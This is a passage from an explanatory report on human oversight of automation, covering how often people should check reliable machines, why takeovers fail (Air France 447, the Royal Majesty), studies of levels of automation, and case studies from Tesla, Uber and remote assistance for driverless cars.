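With *c* = 1 and *L* = 200, the best intervals are as follows.

| Failures per hour (λ) | Best interval between checks | Average time until a failure is noticed | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2.00 |
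| 0.001 | 3.2 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 10 hours | 5 hours | 0.20 |

When a machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, the person should check it a tenth as often, and each failure will then last ten times as long. The operator of the most reliable machine in the table could follow the best policy and still miss a fault for nine hours, and an investigator might well call that operator complacent. Checking that machine every hour would cost about 1.01 per hour, five times as much as the best policy.

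In this model, small mistakes in how often someone checks add fairly little to the total loss. Checking half or twice as often as they should raises it 25% above the minimum. Because the best checking rate varies with the square root of the failure rate, a person has to underestimate the failure rate fourfold to check half as often as they should. But someone who underestimates it a hundredfold will check a tenth as often as they should, and their loss will be five times the minimum. An error of that size is easy to make with a very reliable machine, because one user sees too few failures to learn much about the true rate.

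### Can sensible checking explain the experiments?

Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to the 1993 experiment. We can't say that participants should have caught more than 33% of the failures without knowing how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with poor tracking or a badly managed fuel tank.

But a low failure rate cannot be the whole explanation. If people simply checked in proportion to the need, those with constantly poor automation should have caught the most failures. If the 33% is an average over two equal groups, they could have caught at most 66%, even if the group with better automation caught none. People whose automation alternated caught 82%, although it failed less often on average than the constantly poor automation.

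A more charitable explanation is that checking is more valuable when reliability keeps changing, because a person also learns from each check how good the machine is at the moment. The model above leaves out this benefit because in it the person knows λ, and λ never changes. In real work λ can change without warning, so some checks are worth making just to find out whether the old estimate still holds.

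Bagheri and Jamieson tried to settle the question by calculating how participants in such a simulation should divide their attention. Their model, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, assigns penalties to different ways of dividing it. The best policy was the same however reliable the automation was. By this standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others, which supports the original experiment. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson regard this as inconsistent with complacency, which should make monitoring worse over time. Practice therefore seems to have improved people's monitoring without removing the problem.

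Reliability changed the best interval between checks tenfold in the table but made no difference to the best policy here, because the failures do harm in different ways. In the table, losses build up steadily until someone notices the failure, so a late check still helps. In a flight simulation, participants have only a short time to respond to a malfunction, and a check after that is useless.

Suppose instead, then, that a failure does a fixed harm *K* unless someone notices it within a time *w*. Checking more often than every *w* hours is wasteful, because a check every *w* hours already catches everything. If the interval *T* is longer than *w*, a check catches only a fraction *w*/*T* of failures, and the cost per hour is:

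- *c*/*T* + λ*K*(1 − *w*/*T*) = λ*K* + (*c* − λ*Kw*)/*T*

If λ*Kw* is greater than *c*, this cost rises as *T* gets longer, so the best policy is to check every *w* hours. If λ*Kw* is less than *c*, the best policy is never to check. With a deadline of half an hour, a harm of 100,000 and a cost of 1 per check, a person should check every half-hour whether the machine fails once in 100 hours or once in 10,000. The best interval stays the same until failures become rarer than once in 50,000 hours, when checking is no longer worthwhile. This is only one set of assumptions, but it shows that rarer failures don't always justify less frequent checks.

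The Royal Majesty is closer to the case with a deadline, because the officers had about 33 hours to find the GPS fault before the ship ran aground. The grounding cost about $7 million. The GPS had worked for about three and a half years, or roughly 30,000 hours. Assuming one failure per 30,000 hours, comparing the GPS with Loran-C every 33 hours would have been worth up to $7,700 per check. Even if only one such failure in a hundred led to an accident, each check would have been worth $77 and taken an officer a few minutes, so it is hard to defend the officers' neglect of Loran-C as a sensible way to save effort.

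The calculation does use a deadline that nobody could have known in advance. If a fault near a coast leaves only one hour, the checks have to be hourly, and with the same one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident, each is worth only about $2.30. Checking is then much less clearly worthwhile, and a watch officer might reasonably decide to spend the time looking out of the window instead.

### Can a more reliable machine be more dangerous?

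If people relax faster than machines improve, better automation might lead to more accidents. Arbital, a website that hosted articles on AI alignment, calls this the *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*. In its example, the driver of a car that makes the right decision 99% of the time has to grab the wheel every day, and so stays alert. If the car is right 99.99% of the time, the driver has to step in on only one day in 100. The driver relaxes and gets out of practice, and after a couple of months the car crashes. A car that is always right is safe even if the driver relaxes.

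In the example, the worse car needs its driver to intervene every day, and the better car once in 100 days. Even if the better car's driver missed every failure, it would have only one accident in 100 days, so the worse car is safer only if its driver misses fewer than one failure in 100. In the 1993 experiment, even the more watchful participants missed 18%. At that rate, the worse car would crash about once every five or six days, far more often than the better car would with a driver who never intervened.

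Drivers may well miss fewer than 1% of obvious and frequent errors, so the valley could exist. It is more plausible when an improvement is small. If a machine fails half as often but people become three times as likely to miss each failure, accidents go up by half. The checking model has no valley because the person in it never relaxes more than they should, so total cost always falls as λ falls.

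### Is complacency a folk model?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept of complacency, their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking the first label down into measurable parts, that no evidence could disprove them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They want researchers to study what people do and rely less on inferred states of mind.

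*Complacency*, an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, describes how various authors have equated complacency with overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion, and loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). None of these explains how someone came to miss a particular warning. The article also reports critics' point that missing a signal doesn't prove that a person failed to look. A person can look often enough and still miss a faint signal, or see it and want more evidence before acting. To prove complacency, an investigator would have to show that the person looked less often than was best, and in most real jobs nobody can say exactly how often that is.

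Accident reports sometimes use "complacency" for errors that don't involve monitoring a machine. When the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was its most common classification, at 75%. In a near miss near Doncaster in May 2015, a team had walked back from a work site unharmed with trains still running, so after lunch they assumed they could do so again. All of them agreed that complacency was a factor, though they had misjudged a known danger rather than missed a signal while monitoring a machine. Aerossurance describes a proposal by Innes-Jones to explain such cases by how people perceive risks and how much risk they tolerate, which at least separates workers who don't see a danger from those who see it and carry on.

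In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three related concepts against critics: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support all three and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings. The concepts also lead to falsifiable predictions.

The reply is strong for complacency when researchers record how often people look, as in the spacecraft experiments. The controllers' eye movements are similar evidence, and could have counted against complacency if those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar as much as the others did. The reply is weaker for the 1993 experiment, where researchers inferred complacency from missed failures. It does not help an investigator whose only evidence is an accident and a missed warning.

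In *The ironies of human factors* (2024), Hollnagel and Dekker broaden their earlier criticism, tracing the field's problems to the view of people as components of a work system. The checking model is open to this criticism because it treats the person as a sensor that switches on every *T* hours. It can show that the Royal Majesty's officers should have compared the GPS with Loran-C, but not why they thought their hourly plotting already served as a check. To find that out, an investigator has to ask what the officers thought the plotting was for and who had taught them to do it that way.

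## Does more automation make it harder for a person to take over?

In a takeover, a person takes control when automation fails or reaches its limits. After noticing the failure, the person has to understand what is happening, decide what to do, and do it, often in very little time. An officer who noticed the GPS fault on the Royal Majesty would have had hours to do this, but a pilot may have seconds.

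People who no longer perform a task are "out of the loop". They lack current knowledge of the task and eventually the skill to do it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) applies the term to people who supervise a computer, watch for faults, or only accept or reject what the computer proposes. Being out of the loop can interfere with every step of a takeover.

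### Noticing and understanding

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. Endsley's 1988 definition, repeated in slides from her company, SA Technologies, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant things, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. For a pilot, reading a fuel gauge at 20% is perception, realising that it should read 40% is comprehension, and working out that the tank will be empty before the next airport is projection.

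People often miss automation failures because they have stopped checking, but they can also check and still miss them. Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students manage faults in the spacecraft simulation, 42 of them with an automated aid. After almost two hours of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 followed it. Eleven of those 18 had opened all the readings needed to recognize the error. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and seem not to have taken in what they saw. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

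In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that imitates an expert's reasoning. The experiment had five levels of automation, from none to full. When the expert system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide, especially after full automation. Slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. People who had relied on the system still knew the basic facts but understood less well what they meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people process information less actively when a machine makes the decisions. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, add that people who had kept a part in the decisions were better able to do the task by hand.

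Bainbridge explains why this understanding is hard to recover quickly. An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps in mind a set of predictions and decisions based on them, such as which tank will need attention next, rather than a list of readings. These take time to build up. Some manual operators used to come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation at once must act without this preparation and on minimal information.

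### Deciding and acting

To deal with an unusual fault, an operator has to devise a new strategy from knowledge of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argues that people who only monitor a machine have trouble developing and retaining this knowledge. It is harder to recall when seldom used, and it develops only through trying things and seeing whether they work, so classroom lessons without practice do little good. In 1983, many automated plants still had operators who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that these plants were relying on skills the next generation would never acquire.

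Manual skill deteriorates as well, particularly the sense of how much to adjust a control and when. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Suppose a tank is 10 degrees too cold. An operator who overcorrects by 80% each time makes it 8 degrees too hot, then 6.4 degrees too cold, and after ten corrections it is still off by about 1 degree. Overcorrecting by more than 100% makes each swing larger than the last.

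An operator who is out of practice has to wait for the result of each action before choosing the next. If a plant's temperature moves the wrong way, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the correction. Yet a takeover usually happens because something is wrong, so it requires unusual actions and more skill than normal operation does.

Operators may know that automation makes it harder for them to take over. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the plant to manual. One benefit of keeping a skill is that operators know they could take over if necessary.

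### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The speed readings no longer matched, so the autopilot and automatic thrust control switched off. The aircraft also lost the software protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

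One of the pilots took over within seconds of the autopilot switching off and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the switch-off, and everyone aboard died.

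The crew knew the autopilot was off, but the takeover failed because they did not understand what the aircraft was doing and so did not lower the nose and keep it down. The stall warning made this harder. It stopped at very low measured speeds because the computers rejected the data it relied on. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. The right action therefore seemed to make things worse, an extreme case of the misleading feedback that Bainbridge described.

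The French investigators, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the co-pilots of Air France Flight 447 had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed readings there. The accident is therefore only partly an example of pilots losing their skills to automation, though it is often cited as one. Automation still contributed, because autopilots do nearly all the flying at cruising altitude and so leave pilots little chance to learn. The accident shows how a takeover can fail, but other crews kept control after similar icing in Airbus aircraft, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

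### Keeping people able to take over

To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. If that is not feasible, they need to practise on a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of the process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. For unforeseen faults, trainers can teach only general strategies, such as how to solve problems with the information at hand.

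Practice cannot replace the time needed to understand a situation, so Bainbridge's advice also depends on how fast a process goes wrong:

- If it can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can reasonably take over.
- If there is less time, an operator can gain some by performing responses practised until they are automatic. Where these involve more actions than a person can manage, the machine should do some of them.
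- If it fails within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

Flight 447 belongs in the middle group. The crew had minutes to respond, and keeping the aircraft's existing pitch and thrust would have given them time to think, but they would have had to do this almost by reflex.

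### The automation conundrum

Bainbridge was writing about people who no longer did the task by hand. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) makes a broader claim, the "automation conundrum". As designers add more automation to a system and make it more reliable and able to handle a wider range of conditions, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed.

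In the slides *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), Endsley gives three reasons why automation makes it harder for a person to take over. People monitor less well as they come to trust the automation. They also get less information, whether designers removed it on purpose or it was lost by accident. For example, someone watching an autopilot doesn't feel the resistance of the wheel as they would when steering by hand. Finally, people understand a process less well when they watch it than when they control it.

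The conundrum combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people cope worse with failures when the machine normally does more of the task. Researchers have tested this by comparing different degrees of automation. The second is that people cope worse when the machine fails less often. The experiments on monitoring with constant and varying reliability bear on this claim.

### What did 18 experiments find?

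The best-known test is a meta-analysis published in 2014. Three of its four researchers later defended it in Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A higher degree of automation should give better results while the automation works and worse results when it fails. The researchers call this expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

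The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment from worst to best and treated statistically insignificant differences as ties. They calculated a rank correlation for each experiment. The correlation is +1 if the measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and about 0 if there is no consistent trend.

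| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on returning to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages were in the expected direction, but only the benefit for routine performance was consistent. Performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. More automation increased workload in two experiments and improved awareness in two.

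One of the exceptions suggests how more automation might help a person take over. Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People using the second aid coped better after it broke down, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the conditions also differed in time pressure, and practice had strong effects, so Manzey and colleagues think the result is hard to interpret.

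The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared aids that analyse information with aids that choose an action. In these experiments, more automation went with better routine performance (an average correlation of +0.68) and worse performance after a failure (−0.90). The researchers suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and advised designers to give people who may have to take over some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

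The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments tested a return to manual work, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. In one of them, the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students first worked by hand for 40 minutes. Three groups then used an aid for two hours before returning to manual work for another 40 minutes. One group's aid only diagnosed faults, another's also recommended actions, and the third's also carried them out once the student agreed.

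After returning to manual work, students in the first two groups kept the oxygen level within its target range much better than at the start, presumably because of practice. Students whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start. The groups did not differ in how quickly or accurately they diagnosed faults by hand, and Manzey and colleagues call the evidence of harm weak.

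In the meta-analysis, however, this small effect became a strong correlation, because the correlation used only the ranking of the three aids. The two less automated aids tied and the most automated one ranked below both, so of the three possible pairs, two counted against automation and none in its favour. This gives a correlation of −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82, which would have been the same if the group with the most automated aid had lost control of the spacecraft completely. The harm also appeared only when the aid carried out actions, one stage later than the boundary the meta-analysis identified.

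Another experiment points to the same stage. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, at ten levels of automation. In half the runs, students had to take control without warning three times, for a minute each time. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that students recovered better from failures when they still helped carry out the task. According to Willems and Heiney's summary, students recovered more slowly when they could line up targets in advance, perhaps because they were focused on what came next. But situation awareness was better at some of the higher levels of automation, so poor awareness cannot be the only reason for a poor takeover.

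### Does the effect appear in real control rooms?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that results from students with a few hours of training apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and in those the degree of automation mostly made no difference. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear operators used four levels of automated procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator. Situation awareness improved considerably with more automation, while performance and workload did not change.

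That seriously challenges the claim about awareness, but it is much weaker evidence about takeovers, because only one of these five experiments measured a return to manual work. That experiment, Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers, found no effect of the degree of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether "more automation" has a definite meaning in a real cockpit or control room. They cite an American aviation report on several airlines that had described their cockpit automation as a series of ordered levels. After some experience, the airlines stopped doing this because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic thrust and other features on and off in combinations that can't be ranked in a single order.

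The full report of a control-room experiment, published in 2019, concluded that the results did not support the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. Their main objection is that the "failure" was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the automation, which guided operators through procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults should not make them worse at it while it works, so the lumberjack effect would also predict no harm.

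Wickens and colleagues also object to how the experiment measured awareness. Operators had to judge which readings were important at a given moment, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the fault, and with eight crews per condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that out-of-the-loop problems increased with more automation.

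The objection about the valve seems right, and it is enough to show that the experiment did not refute the lumberjack effect. The other objections are only partly convincing. A small sample might explain why performance did not change, but not why awareness improved. Operators' ratings are weak evidence when measured performance does not match them, because operators may share the common belief that automation makes people rusty. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the effect occurs in complex workplaces.

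Two older studies of professionals give the effect some support. Willems and Heiney had 16 certified air traffic controllers work with paper flight strips, with electronic strips that flagged conflicts, or with a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out plans. More automation lowered their situation awareness and increased their workload. But where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it higher with more automation. The tool was new to the controllers, which may explain some of the extra workload. The study also covered ordinary work, not takeovers.

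In the other study, which Manzey and colleagues describe, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots in simulated icing. Some pilots had an aid that identified where ice had formed, and others had one that also recommended a response. Both aids improved decisions when accurate, but pilots did worse with an inaccurate aid than with none. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. Pilots often followed the advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it was wrong. This is the best evidence here that a higher degree of automation can harm professionals' performance, but the study tested the effect of bad advice and does not show how well pilots would fly after the aid stopped working.

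### What does the conundrum imply for safety?

A more reliable machine can be safer even if the person watching it relaxes or gets worse at taking over. The rate of unhandled failures is the machine's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that people don't handle. In the following invented example, people handle 90% of an older machine's failures but only 40% of an improved machine's.

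| Machine | Failures per million hours | Share people handle | Unhandled failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Ten times as reliable | 1 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Twice as reliable | 5 | 40% | 3.0 |

The conundrum holds for both improved machines, but only the last is more dangerous than the old one. The share of failures that people don't handle is now six times as large, so the new machine is safer than the old one only if it fails less than a sixth as often, which means fewer than 1.7 times per million hours.

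Smaller losses at each step of a takeover would be enough to cut the share of failures that people handle from 90% to about 40%. To take over, a person has to notice the failure, understand it, decide what to do and act. If each step succeeds 97.4% of the time, people handle 0.974⁴, or 90%, of failures. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, they handle 0.8⁴, or 41%. Perfecting just one step, for example with an alarm that made people notice every failure, would then raise the share only to 0.8³, or 51%.

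The share of failures that people handle can also fall when nobody has become worse at taking over. Suppose nine of the old machine's ten failures are easy and one is hard, and that people handle about 96% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, or 90% overall. If designers then eliminate all the easy failures, people handle 40% of those that remain, as in the second row of the table. This improvement can only make the machine safer, because it removes failures without changing how people respond to the rest. To show that automation has made people worse at taking over, a researcher has to compare their responses to the same kind of failure at different levels of automation, as the better experiments do.

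The calculation also complicates Bainbridge's advice on training, because each hour of training prevents fewer accidents on a more reliable machine, even though its operators need it more. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators get no practice at work. If training raises the share of failures that people handle from 40% to 70%, it prevents 1.5 unhandled failures per million hours on the machine that fails five times in that period, but only 0.3 on the machine that fails once.

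## How has the human role changed from driver assistance to driverless cars?

Cars on public roads now range from those that only keep their distance from the car in front to those with nobody at the wheel, so they show how the human role changes while the task stays the same. If a road crew has closed a motorway lane with cones, someone or something has to notice the cones, decide where to go and move over in time.

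| Arrangement | Who watches for the cones | Who responds | Time to respond | Whose trust matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control (Level 1) | Driver | Driver | From when the cones come into view | Driver's |
| Partial automation (Level 2) | Driver | Driver | The same, minus any time spent looking away | Driver's |
| Test car with a safety operator | Operator | Operator | The same | Operator's and employer's |
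| Conditional automation (Level 3) | Car | Car, or driver on request | About 10 seconds after a request | Driver's |
| Driverless service (Level 4) | Car | Car, sometimes with remote advice | Seconds, or longer if the car can wait | Operating company's and regulator's |

### Driver assistance and partial automation

Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead, reached consumers in 1995. Drivers using it still steer. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) cites an older finding that people who steer have to look at the road and correct their course at least every three seconds. Steering therefore keeps drivers' eyes on the road even if they aren't trying to monitor anything. Partial automation also steers, so the main reason left to watch the road is that the car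 might make a mistake.

In the 32 studies that de Winter and colleagues combined, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 out of 100 when driving by hand, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, and 22.7 when the car controlled both speed and steering. In 12 studies, drivers completed 2.6 times as many tasks on a screen when the car controlled both speed and steering as when they drove by hand. With adaptive cruise control, they completed 1.1 times as many.

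A more recent review, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), found no overall difference in mental workload between supervising a partially automated car and driving manually. It combined 41 studies, 19 of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants in total. The earlier review relied on drivers' own ratings, drew mostly on simulator studies, and included cars that do not need constant supervision, which may explain the large drop it found.

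Drivers looked away from the road more with partial automation, by about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. Some of the extra glances were at the instrument panel, where a driver may have good reason to check what the system is doing. But glances at other things off the road also increased, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising the car bores drivers, who look around to keep themselves busy. That could explain why measured workload stayed the same, but the idea is hard to test because it would fit the results whether or not workload dropped.

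The evidence that drivers turn to other tasks, such as texting, is weaker. The small overall increase came from three simulator samples with a large effect (0.76 standard deviations). In the seven on-road samples, the effect was 0.11 and not statistically significant. Studies that found no effect also seemed less likely to be published. Experience with partial automation may matter. In an on-road study by Naujoks and colleagues, the 32 drivers as a group did not do more other tasks with it switched on, but those who were used to it did.

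### What investigators found in Tesla crashes

In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's partial automation, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that in that time the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Autopilot monitored attention by measuring the force on the steering wheel. A driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road, and the NTSB concluded that steering force was a poor measure of attention.

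In March 2018 another Tesla on Autopilot steered into a barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver also died. The NTSB thought he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone, and it again criticised Tesla's monitoring of the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, later examined hundreds of crashes involving Autopilot and reported in 2024 that 467 of them had enough data to classify. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers.

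These investigations show that some drivers stopped watching and that the cars didn't prevent it. We can't tell from them whether Autopilot increased the number of crashes, because they leave out the occasions when a driver was watching and took over in time.

### The test crash in Tempe

Companies that develop driverless cars first test them with a safety operator, an employee who sits at the wheel and takes over if the software makes a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

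According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for one second because Uber's engineers wanted to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. The audible warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

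The operator had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

It also blamed Uber for poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of its operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier put two employees in each car but later cut this to one. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

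The engineers' choices made sense only if the operator was watching. A one-second delay before braking does little harm if a person is ready to brake, but here it used up most of the time left. The company relied on the operator, and the operator relied on the car, without either checking very closely.

### Conditional automation and takeover times

In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away until the car prompts them to take over, so designers have to know how long drivers take to do so. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

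Many of these experiments used urgent situations, where people react quickly. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been doing nothing else and 6.1 for those who had been reading.

Takeover time also measures only how soon a driver starts to drive, and the driving may be poor at first. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. De Winter and colleagues found that drivers of highly automated cars were more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if they were motivated to look for objects, but less aware if they were doing something else. The second result is more relevant to Level 3 because its main attraction is that drivers are allowed to look away.

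United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems give the driver at least 10 seconds after an ordinary request to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. That is enough time for most drivers in these experiments, but not all, so the car must be able to stop safely without the driver.

A car also has to see far ahead to give ten seconds' warning. It travels 167 metres in that time at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. At the higher speed, it would have to recognise the cones around a closed lane from 361 metres away, or know about them from a map. This helps explain why the first products worked only in slow traffic.

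Mercedes-Benz began selling such a system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022. At first it worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and later at up to 95 km/h. In January 2026 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes was leaving it out of the revised S-Class, its flagship car, because of high costs and weak demand.

A Level 3 driver needs a more specific kind of trust than a Level 2 driver. They have to trust the car to detect when the driver has to take over, but must not trust it to keep driving after it issues a takeover request. If they ignore a request because the car has coped so far, they lose time they may need to take control.

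### How does remote assistance work?

A driverless car has nobody on board who can take over, but the company can still provide remote assistance, in which people elsewhere advise the car while it drives itself. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they do this. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's staff advise its driverless trucks much as a dispatcher advises a human driver. The staff cannot steer or brake the trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, it is supposed to reach safety by itself, for example by leaving the freeway.

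In Waymo's reply to Markey, the process has these steps:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive round, and sends a request. It keeps control and continues to work on the problem.
2. The system passes the request to a free agent with the right certification for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The car checks the suggestion against its own sensors, and then follows, delays or rejects it.
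5. The agent returns to a common pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet.

The exchange usually takes seconds, and in most cases the car solves the problem before the agent answers. In one example from Waymo, the car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to find a place to pull over.

Unlike safety operators, remote agents don't watch a car for long periods in case something happens, so a decline in vigilance should matter less. But they start each request "out of the loop", to use the term applied to takeovers, because they don't know what the car has just been doing. Their job is feasible only because most questions are narrow and the car can usually wait.

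### One agent for 43 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 cars. The number of cars per agent is lower when some cars are parked or charging, and it may have changed since then as Waymo's fleet has grown.

The ratio is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, while Waymo's cars complete about 400,000 rides and drive 4 million miles. That is about 34 rides and 340 miles per agent-hour. If each request took 30 seconds, an agent could handle 120 an hour, or about 3.5 per ride, so the cars could be making several requests per ride or hardly any.

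The number of agents needed also depends on whether requests come at different times. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all. Something like this happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked an agent to confirm. Waymo said the surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most did not get stuck, but a few stationary cars can block a street.

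### What did the companies tell Senator Markey?

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the seven companies' replies and their answers to follow-up questions. The delays in the table are one-way transmission times and do not include the time an agent takes to think.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Delay in milliseconds | Where staff work |
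|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140; 500 at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California |
| Waymo | No | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | No | 333 at worst | United States |

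Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. A US-based agent can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

Markey's first criticism is that no company would disclose how often its staff intervene. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not informative because its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair point, but Markey had also asked how often an agent's input changed what the car did, which would be a much better measure of how far the cars depend on people. Waymo kept that figure confidential too. Motional gave a partial answer. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for only about 6% now. These are shares of the total, so they do not show whether the total has fallen.

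His second criticism is that companies are setting their own limits on delay, when research cited in the report suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 65 mph a car travels about 7 metres in 250 milliseconds. That would matter a great deal if someone in the Philippines were steering, but it matters much less when the car is driving itself and the agent needs several seconds to answer anyway. Tesla's staff can steer, so its missing delay figure is the most relevant one, although at 10 mph a car travels only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

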